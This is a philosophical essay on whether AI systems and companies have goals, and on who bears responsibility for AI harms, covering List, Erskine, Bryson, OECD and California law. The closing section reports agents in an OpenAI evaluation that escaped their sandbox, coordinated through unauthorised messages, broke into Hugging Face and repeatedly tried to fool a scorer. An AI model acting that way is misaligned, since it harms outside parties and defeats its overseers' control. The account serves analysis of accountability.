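Individualists can also point out that directors don't always vote honestly. Ben thinks the plant is affordable but unsafe. If the board votes on the two conditions separately, Ben can stop the plant by voting that it is unaffordable. The board's official view is then that it can't afford the plant, although two of its three directors think it can. The board may cancel other projects as a result. We would predict this board's next decisions better from what Ben wants than from the board's official view.

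This is a good objection to calling a badly run board an agent, but it is weaker against a large company where people come and go. Suppose the bakery's finance director leaves, and her successor, who has quite different private ambitions, closes the same two shops the first director would have closed. Someone could have predicted the closures from the profit target, but not from the two directors' biographies.

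List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a test that fits such cases. A state such as an intention is the cause that makes the difference to an action if the action wouldn't have happened without that state, but would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. A person's intention passes this test, but the particular pattern of firing in their brain usually fails, because they would have done the same thing if a few neurons had fired differently. In the bakery's case, the profit target passes and the finance director's private ambitions fail.

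Some individualists won't accept this, because they think a goal requires a mind. In the terms that *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) uses for a view from the 1960s, they think groups can have "aggregated" agency, which is the agency of their members put together, but never "conglomerated" agency, which would belong to the organisation itself. They can still use the profit target to predict the bakery's behaviour, but they will call it a convenient summary of what thousands of people do. But we can also use that summary to make predictions about people the company hasn't hired yet, so it is at least as real as Dennett's patterns.

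### List's step from companies to software

List's parallel between group agents and AI systems goes like this:

1. Anything that has representations and goals and can act on them is an intentional agent.
2. Some companies and states meet these conditions, although none of them has a brain.
3. So it doesn't matter what an agent is made of. In List's terms, the "hardware" can be biological, social or electronic.
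4. An AI system can therefore be an agent with goals too, if its internal states do the same work.
5. If it is, its agency is distinct from that of the people who designed, own or operate it.

List goes so far as to describe group agents as AI systems that run on people instead of on electronics.

List, too, thinks a moral agent must not only have goals but also be able to judge what is right and respond to those judgements. To be fit to bear responsibility, it also needs the information required to assess its choices, and control over which option it takes. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures. If a customer complains that a heater is dangerous, an ethics committee can consider the complaint and the company can withdraw the heater. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't do the equivalent, but in 2021 he thought there was still a big gap between having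 goals and being a moral agent.

List also acknowledges that the directors' votes make up the board's decision, whereas engineers only cause an AI system to be the way it is. AI systems have no counterpart to the discursive dilemma, but List doesn't think his argument needs one. The dilemma is a reply to the suspicion that a group's view is nothing more than its members' views, and nobody suspects that the budget adviser's choice of bus route is just the sum of its engineers' opinions about buses. List, too, compares engineers to parents, who don't perform their adult children's actions.

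The parallel shows that a thing can have goals even if it isn't human and even if people made it for a purpose. It isn't evidence that any particular AI system has goals. In the later article, List responds to the worry, which Goldstein and Levinstein share, that language models are too inconsistent to have beliefs and desires. He argues that representing the world accurately helps a system predict text, so beliefs may develop as a by-product of training. He cites researchers who found representations of places and dates inside language models that stayed the same however they worded the prompt. Like the Othello finding, this is evidence of beliefs, not goals. List's test of what makes the difference is more useful for goals. The adviser would pass it, as the bakery did, if altering its internal target changed its drafts and small changes elsewhere in the network didn't.

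The law already recognises companies as agents with rights, although they aren't human. Laukyte (2017) argues in *Artificial agents among us* that it would therefore be inconsistent to refuse similar rights to an artificial agent that meets the same conditions as companies. These conditions are rationality, interaction with other agents, responsibility, and personhood, which here means being able to take part in a system of mutual obligations. The rationality condition is easy to meet. An ordinary thermostat may meet it, though one set to 25 degrees that responds to a reading of 15 by cooling the room to 10 does not.

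Responsibility is much harder for a machine than for a group because, as Laukyte concedes, a group can tell right from wrong through its members, and a machine has no members. Laukyte answers that machines could learn from watching people behave well, and that nothing in principle prevents them from learning to reason about right and wrong. But as Laukyte admits, a machine could imitate good behaviour without understanding what is good about it. Laukyte also follows Dennett in describing machines only "as if" they had motives. That may be enough for deciding which legal rights would be useful, but it doesn't show that a machine's goals are real.

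### Who keeps the goal alive?

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think comparing AI systems with companies is a mistake. They write about moral responsibility, but their main reason also applies to goals: unlike an AI system, a company consists of people and acts only through them.

Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a racist programmer who builds software that approves mortgages, and who later gives up racism. The software goes on rejecting the same people. But if the members of a racist organisation all gave up their racism, they would start removing its racist policies, and its behaviour would change. Oddly, this makes the software look more independent of its maker than the organisation is of its members. They accept that the software is independent in this way, and think it may be easier to argue for an AI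 system's responsibility directly than by analogy with companies.

But continuing to do something isn't the same as pursuing it. The software would show signs of trying to exclude these people only if it found another way to do so when the first was blocked, for example by using first names to single them out after the bank deleted applicants' postcodes.

Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that a company can intend something, and that thing can happen, without the company having done it. In their example, a Mafia boss plans to murder a rival at a wedding, but his toddler, who thinks he is holding a toy gun, shoots the man first. The boss's plan didn't cause the death. Similarly, a company's mission may be to make a town prosperous, but the town may get rich only because somebody finds gas under it. List can accept this point, since his third condition requires an agent to act on its goals.

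The difference between companies and software matters most when the goal is abstract. Suppose a housing association aims to provide decent homes and measures its progress by the number of repairs. A contractor starts recording every dripping tap as three repairs, so the reported number rises. A caretaker then reports that the flats are still damp, and the board changes the measure. The association has kept its goal because someone who works there understands that repairs are meant to make the homes decent. If everyone there had cared only about the number of repairs, the association would have continued to pursue that number.

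Companies may also depend on their members to care about things. Some philosophers argue that a group can be blameworthy only if it has something like feelings, which it gets from its members. If a group also needs these feelings to have a goal like fairness, then companies are not evidence that software without feelings could have such a goal.

List partly answers this. He allows that a company may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do, but thinks it matters only that the company as a whole responds, not how. That seems right, and it means an AI system doesn't need a caretaker as long as something else does the caretaker's job.

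The model's own grasp of the concept might do it. If the adviser discounts a plan because the extra income comes only from nursery fees, it is doing for prosperity what the caretaker did for housing. Other AI systems might also do it. *How to Count AIs* proposes "A-corps", companies run by AI systems. A few large models with a shared vision of the company's goals would act as its founders and delegate smaller tasks to cheaper models. The system in charge at the start would have a strong incentive to give broad powers only to systems it was confident shared its goals. Such a company could keep its goal while replacing its models one by one, as human companies do with their staff. But if the founders were all copies of one model, they might all mistake repair counts for decent homes, and none of them would be able to notice the mistake.

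### Erskine on institutions and machines

The political theorist Toni Erskine thinks that many institutions qualify as moral agents but that no current machine does. Her talk at a workshop in Oxford, which appears in the programme of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), distinguished flesh-and-blood, institutional and synthetic moral agency. Erskine holds that every moral agent must be able to deliberate, to reflect on its actions and its reasons for them, and to act on the result. This standard isn't very high, since most adults meet it even though they reason imperfectly and lack most of the knowledge they would need.

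An institution meets it, on her account, if it has:

- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities, and that lasts over time
- a way of making decisions that can commit it to a policy some or all of its members oppose, and that lets it review its reasons
- a way of turning those decisions into action
- a conception of itself as a unit

Erskine counts most states and multinational companies as moral agents. The G7, an informal group of rich countries, doesn't qualify because it has no formal structure for deciding and acting as one body. Erskine doesn't think an institution needs consciousness or emotions to be a moral agent, so lacking them doesn't disqualify machines either.

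In Erskine's view, machines lack a sufficiently strong kind of autonomy. The Phalanx, a naval weapon system, can find a target, track it and fire at it without human help, but it can't question the instructions that make it do so. To be a synthetic moral agent, a machine would have to be able to evaluate and revise its own programming, and to choose differently for its own reasons. Until a machine can do that, she holds, the plans and preferences that guide it are those of its engineers and operators.

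This is a convincing reason for denying that the Phalanx is a moral agent. It is a weaker reason for denying that machines have goals, because a fox has goals even though it can't revise them on reflection. The claim about engineers' preferences also doesn't fit the program in CoinRun, since no engineer wanted it to run to the wall. Language models are harder to classify than the Phalanx. They can generate criticism of their own drafts and arguments against their instructions, but this doesn't show that they can change what they pursue.

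In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä set a stricter standard than Erskine does. They argue that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would lack autonomy because of its history. A company has a similar history, because its founders chose its purpose before it did anything. So anyone who thinks such a history rules out autonomy should probably say the same about companies. According to List, Hakli and Mäkelä do deny that groups are morally responsible, which is consistent with their argument about robots.

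### A goal that takes both people and software

The people around an AI system might also do the caretaker's job. They would then have the understanding, not the system, so perhaps the goal belongs to the people and the system together. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects many organisations to become mixed groups, with both people and AI agents as members. Boeing, for example, might one day use AI agents as engineers, managers and quality inspectors. Storrs-Fox thinks such a company could still grasp moral matters, because its human members could do so on its behalf.

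Storrs-Fox argues that a group is culpable for an action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action, and that a group of people and AI agents can do so only if the people play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. If AI agents at Boeing designed, approved and fitted a faulty part while the human staff worked only on advertising, the company might not be culpable for the part.

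Storrs-Fox argues against the view that the human members form a group of their own and that only this group has the goal. A company's left-handed employees, for example, aren't a group agent, because nothing coordinates them apart from the company they share with their right-handed colleagues. If AI agents took over all the right-handed employees' jobs, it is hard to see how that would turn the left-handed ones into a group agent. The mixed group of humans and AI agents may be the only group agent in such a company.

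A town council is different because it was already a group agent before it bought an AI adviser. Even so, an explanation of the town's budgets may have to include both the council and the adviser. Suppose the councillors decide that prosperity has to reach the poorest streets, and the adviser finds ways to achieve this that no councillor would have thought of. When one method fails, the adviser proposes another, and when nursery fees distort the figures, a councillor notices. Together they pursue prosperity more fully than either would alone, because the councillors would miss most of the options and the adviser would try only to improve the figures.

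Suppose instead that the councillors get busy and approve every draft without reading it. They still understand prosperity, but their understanding no longer affects the budget, so the town in effect pursues whatever the adviser pursues, which is probably higher forecast income. If the adviser only adds up the cost of plans the councillors draw up themselves, the goal is the council's alone, just as a hospital's thermometers don't share its goal of curing people.

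The council could test which of these descriptions fits by redoing some old budgets with another company's software and others without the councillors' corrections. If the budgets still serve the same goal with different software, the goal is the council's. If they still serve it without the councillors' corrections, the adviser is pursuing it by itself. If each change on its own stops the budgets from serving that goal, it belongs to the council and the adviser together.

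## Does talk of an AI's goals hide the people responsible for it?

Suppose the busy councillors keep approving the adviser's drafts unread, and one draft ends winter gritting on side roads. A nurse driving home from a night shift skids on ice and breaks her back. When she asks who is responsible, the mayor replies that the adviser aims at prosperity and found gritting poor value for money. Both statements may be true, but the mayor hasn't said who bought the adviser, who stopped reading its drafts, or whether the company knew that the adviser's score doesn't count road accidents.

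Critics of attributing goals to AI have answers like this in mind. Some worry only that such talk tempts people to stop asking questions, while others fear that it could help companies avoid legal responsibility.

### Owners, makers and shell companies

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued since the 1990s that artefacts aren't people and that we shouldn't treat them as people. Bryson holds the owner or operator responsible for what an artefact does, or the manufacturer if it malfunctions. The council would then be responsible for the gritting, because it used the adviser and let the draft through. The company would be responsible if a fault had made the adviser leave accidents out of its calculations.

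Bryson does not rule out machines as moral agents. Societies decide what to build and whom to hold responsible, so they could in principle design machines and laws that put the blame on machines. Bryson thinks this would be a bad choice, with substantial drawbacks and almost no benefit to anyone. The argument therefore applies whether or not the adviser pursues a goal, because we can choose to hold the council and the company responsible either way.

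Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that we can hold people to account for AI, though many say it is too complex or too autonomous, because we have held banks and governments to account for centuries. The people who run them also learn and act on their own initiative, and their brains are harder to inspect than any software. We manage it by keeping records of who did what and why. Bryson writes that within a week of every fatal driverless car crash, the world has known what the car perceived, how it interpreted this and why it acted as it did. Bryson wants software developers to record who wrote which code and why, to document their tests, and to be liable for damage unless they can prove that they took proper care.

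A language model's behaviour is harder to explain than a car's. A log can show which figures the adviser read and what it wrote about gritting, but the experiments on language models showed that this may not reveal what it was pursuing. To find the people responsible, though, the nurse only needs to know who set the score, who tested it on winter budgets, and when the councillors stopped reading the drafts, all of which ordinary records can show.

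Bryson's best-known warning is that an AI system with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company". In *Piercing the AI veil*, Bryson traces the warning to a 2017 article written with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. A shell company exists mostly on paper, and its owners can use it to shield themselves from debts and lawsuits. If the adviser were a legal person, the nurse might sue it and win but find that it owned nothing, while the company that sold it kept the profits. Bryson adds that the law deters people because they suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and that nobody knows how to build a system that such losses would deter in the same way.

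This warning applies directly to the A-corps that *How to Count AIs* proposes, the companies run by AI systems. Their defenders could reply that fines change what an ordinary company does, even though it doesn't suffer either. The bakery chain that pursued profit would avoid fines because they reduce profit. An AI system that pursued profit might do the same without feeling anything, so deterrence may require only that the system pursue a goal. But that doesn't help the nurse if the A-corp has no money. The shell company problem is mainly about who holds the money, and lawmakers could reduce it by requiring an A-corp to hold assets or insurance before it did anything dangerous.

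### Harm that nobody could have predicted

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because they can cause harm for which no person seems to be fairly responsible. We normally blame the operator or maker of a machine only if they could know what it would do and could control it. A machine that learns acts on rules that nobody wrote and that its makers may be unable to predict. The makers then lack the knowledge and control that blame requires, and the machine can't be blamed either because it isn't a moral agent. Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or live with the gap.

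Bryson objects to the way people discuss these gaps, as if AI were a new species or disease with fixed effects that we have to discover. AI is a technology, and people can design and use it well or badly. British research funders took a similar view in their 2011 principles of robotics, which Bryson helped to write. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws make robots responsible for behaving well. The British principles replaced them with three rules for developers and two for owners and operators.

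Matthias infers too quickly that someone who can't predict a particular act can't predict that kind of act. A man who lets off fireworks next to a thatched barn can't say which spark will set it alight, but he can easily foresee a fire. The company may not have known that the adviser would cut the gritting. But it knew that it was training the adviser to raise forecast income, and anyone who thinks about that score for a few minutes can see that it rewards cuts whose harm doesn't appear in household income. Developers have also known since the CoinRun experiments that a system can learn a goal nobody intended and pursue it skilfully, so releasing a system without checking for this is their decision.

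So there is no gap if the company knew about the problem and kept quiet, or if it never tested the adviser on an icy winter. Now suppose the company tested the adviser for years, the councillors read every draft carefully, and the adviser still combined four harmless-looking savings in a way that made one road dangerous. In that case, nobody seems to have done anything wrong. Matthias was right that such cases are possible, though they are probably much rarer than the argument suggests.

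List has a proposal that would cover them. It applies to systems that operate freely in uncontrolled surroundings, like driverless cars, or that make high-stakes medical, financial or military decisions on their own. It doesn't apply to robotic floor cleaners or automated trains in tunnels, which he thinks raise no new kind of risk. Regulators would permit the systems it covers only if engineers have made them moral agents, or if there is an arrangement for transferring liability, or both. Under such an arrangement, the company could agree in advance to compensate anyone the adviser injures, whether or not the company is at fault.

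Whether the town's adviser falls under this rule depends on how the councillors use it as well as on the software. The councillors make the decisions as long as they read and amend its drafts, but once they approve everything unread, the adviser is in effect making high-stakes financial decisions by itself. A regulator who looked only at the product would miss this change, because the code would be the same.

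Transferring liability is much more practical than waiting for engineers to build a moral agent, and it compensates the nurse. It doesn't give her someone who deserves blame, but if everyone took proper care, perhaps nobody does. Accident victims were in that position long before AI. It would be unfair, though, for the company to keep the gains from the adviser while the nurse bore the whole cost of its mistakes.

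### Does calling a machine an agent move the blame?

People attribute aims to things on very little evidence. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot with very simple rules, credited it with understanding and empathy. The mayor will therefore have little trouble persuading residents that the adviser has a goal. The important question is whether this belief leads them to blame the council less.

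Freire and colleagues explain that psychologists often sort the mental capacities we attribute to things into experience, which includes pain and pleasure, and agency, which includes planning and self-control as well as moral action. If people tend to attribute the capacities in a group together, a listener who hears that the adviser plans for prosperity may also think it can do wrong. That inference would be a mistake, because something can be an agent without being a moral agent, as a fox is.

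Some early experiments suggest that how an AI is described affects whom people hold responsible. Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied credit rather than blame in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), after Christie's had sold a portrait made with AI for about $432,000. People who saw the AI as more human-like held it more responsible for the work. Describing it as an agent rather than a tool changed how people divided credit among the humans involved. In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI more for wrongdoing when they perceived more of a mind in it. Joo also tested whether they blamed the company less.

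Experimenters should measure blame for the company separately, because people who blame a machine more don't necessarily blame its makers less. The choice of method can easily determine the result. If an experimenter asks people to divide 100 points of blame between the adviser, the council and the company, every point for the adviser has to come from one of the others. If people can instead rate each party from 0 to 100, they may say that the adviser did it and still blame the council entirely.

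In a later series of experiments, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied the people who give machines their goals. They paid participants according to the numbers they reported from rolls of a die, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. In another version, participants delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing how far it should aim for accuracy and how far for profit, and fewer than one in five kept the reports honest. They could leave the machine to work out what "profit" required, without ever telling it to lie.

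This evidence suggests that a vague goal can be useful to people who don't want to feel responsible for how it is achieved, though it is about cheating and doesn't show whom onlookers would blame. A councillor who would never sign an order to stop gritting the streets where nurses live might willingly sign one to "promote prosperity". If so, the problem starts when the council gives the instruction, months before the mayor describes the adviser to anyone.

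An experiment could test the mayor's answer more directly by telling people the story of the accident in three ways:

- The adviser stopped the gritting because it aims at prosperity.
- The council stopped the gritting, using budget software.
- The council approved, without reading it, a draft by an adviser that pursues higher household income and ignores accidents.

The last version attributes a goal to the adviser and describes what the councillors did. If people blamed the council as much after reading it as after reading the second version, attributing the goal would be harmless, and the problem with the mayor's answer would be that it left the council out.

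### Blame is not a fixed sum

Two people can each be fully to blame for the same thing. If a factory manager orders a worker to pour acid into a river, and the worker does it knowing that children swim there, neither can claim to be only half to blame because the other is also guilty. So even if the adviser were a moral agent, its guilt wouldn't automatically reduce the council's.

The adviser probably isn't one, and on Erskine's account no current machine is. If so, it can have a goal without sharing any of the blame. A farmer might put a bull in a field with a public footpath, knowing that it charges at walkers. If it breaks a walker's ribs, we explain the injury by saying that the bull was trying to drive her out of the field. The farmer is still to blame, because he knew what the bull would try to do.

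Calling software "just a tool" can hide the fact people most need to know about it, as the farmer would have done if he had told the walker that the animal was just livestock. A council that thinks of its adviser as a calculator will check it for wrong sums. But a system that pursues a goal can get all its sums right and still find a very effective way of achieving something nobody wanted. If the company's engineers have seen the adviser search for savings whose costs aren't counted in its score, and the sales staff describe it as a calculator, that description misleads the council more than a more ambitious one would.

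Popa holds that an app's goals belong to the people who designed it, which easily explains why designers must answer for the goals they meant it to have. But the company may also be responsible for a goal it never wanted the adviser to have, just as we hold a landlord responsible for a gas leak because he should have had the boiler inspected. Who has a goal and who is responsible for it are different questions, so it is a mistake to deny that a machine has a goal merely to hold its makers responsible.

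### Objectives in the definition, responsibility with people

Some official texts already treat the two questions separately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, used to define an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". In 2023 its members replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the change recognised AI systems' capacity to learn new objectives.

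OECD's *What is AI?* explains what the new wording covers:

- A developer may write an objective directly into a system, as with a game-playing program.
- An objective may be implicit in rules. A driving system with a rule to stop at red lights may have avoiding accidents as its underlying objective, though nobody wrote that into the system.
- An objective may be implicit in training data, as when a language model learns to imitate human writing. The engineers may not know which objectives the data contain.
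- A system may learn more about its objectives as it goes along, as when a recommender system gradually works out what its users prefer.

These objectives differ in kind. Avoiding accidents is a purpose assigned by the driving system's designers, and a system that only follows the rule about red lights needn't pursue it. The objectives hidden in training data may be pursued goals, professed values or neither. The definition is good for deciding which products a law covers, but a system can meet it without having any goals of its own.

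In the same explanation, the OECD quotes its memorandum on the definition, which states that the setting of a system's objectives can "always be traced back to a human" who started the system's development. The OECD adds that the definition deliberately leaves liability aside, and that responsibility for harmful effects ultimately rests with humans. The claim about tracing is true, but it doesn't establish fault. We can trace the CoinRun program's run to the wall back to the engineers because they started the training, but this doesn't mean that they chose the wall or were careless. To show that they were at fault, we would need to know what they could have expected and what they did about it.

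The OECD also points out that some systems go on learning after release, so assurances about their safety at release may no longer hold. It concludes that the developer needs to provide assurances for later versions too, perhaps by building automatic tests into the learning process. Matthias took continued learning as a reason to excuse the makers, whereas the OECD thinks it gives them more to do.

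### What a defendant in California can still argue

California uses almost the same definition in a law about lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. *California AB 316* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, defines artificial intelligence as a system that can work out, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs that influence its surroundings. Defendants who developed, modified or used such a system may not argue in their defence that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law therefore attributes objectives to AI systems without letting these defendants use the systems' autonomy as an excuse.

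If the nurse sued the company and the council in California, they could still raise any other affirmative defence, meaning an argument that can defeat a claim even if the facts behind it are correct. They could also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The company might argue that the nurse would have skidded on a gritted road too, that no careful developer could have foreseen the problem, or that the council had ignored a warning in the manual.

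An earlier version of California's AB 316 didn't say what evidence defendants could still use. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it could prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), answered that the bill ruled out only the claim that the AI caused the harm on its own, and that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case. The final law lists the evidence that defendants may use in a separate paragraph.

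The committee knew of no defendant who had won a case with the argument the bill would ban, so the law mostly guards against a future danger. It also leaves room for a version of Matthias's point. The company can't argue that the adviser acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the adviser did. This is better for the nurse because it directs the court's attention to what people knew instead of to the machine. The court will want to see the company's tests, its warnings and its records of similar incidents.

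The committee's example of a failed attempt to use the argument came from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that it was possible to book at full fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to ask for the discount before they flew, and it refused to pay. According to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and that Moffatt could have followed a link to the correct policy. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it should be obvious to Air Canada that it is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

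Rivers didn't need a theory of chatbots' goals to decide the case. Even if the chatbot had pursued the goal of pleasing customers, and had invented the discount because Moffatt was grieving, the airline would have owed the same sum. The decision concerned only a few hundred dollars, but it shows how little a court may need to know about a machine's goals to decide who pays.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and people harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This narrows the responsibility gap, at least for compensation, though manufacturers can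 generally still avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. In Europe, the nurse might have a claim if she could show that the adviser was defective and that this caused her accident, but a shopkeeper whose trade collapsed because of a bad budget would have to rely on other laws.

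### Motives and blame after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some experimental models could hack. The AI agents it used were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The break-in was not part of the purpose OpenAI had assigned them.

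Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents attacked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains the attack by the agents' motives. Some of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

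The explanation also depends on the agents' false belief that the scorer would read through their work and fail them if they had cheated to get an answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check. Much of what the agents did makes sense only if they wanted a passing score and were mistaken about how to get one. They also tried one way of fooling the scorer after another. This behavior is much stronger evidence that they were pursuing a goal than any questionnaire could provide, though the goal had nothing to do with prosperity or peace.

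The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far more than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't try to decide whether OpenAI had been careful enough. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, writes that the agreement with OpenAI left the effectiveness of its safeguards outside the investigation. Someone who read only the findings about motives might therefore think that the agents alone explained what happened.

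California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At a press conference, Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

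Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. The court has not yet decided the case.

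METR's account of the agents is compatible with California's case against the company, because the state's case relies on a claim about how the agents behave. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models often take destructive and deceptive actions "to complete their assigned tasks". If the models were mere tools with no tendency to pursue a task by forbidden means, the attack would have been much harder to foresee, and OpenAI would have a better defence. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory faces the same problem. That makes the company look less unusual, but it also suggests that it had good reason to expect trouble.

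Asking about an AI's motives can also be a good first step towards finding the human decisions behind its actions. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents like this one and to investigate the most serious ones, asking which motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced them. An investigator could ask who gave the agents impossible tasks, what training had made one of the models so persistent, and who was supposed to be watching. Greenblatt mentions that, by OpenAI's own account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. If the case goes to trial, the court will probably want to know who at OpenAI had noticed this by July, and what they thought the agents were trying to do.
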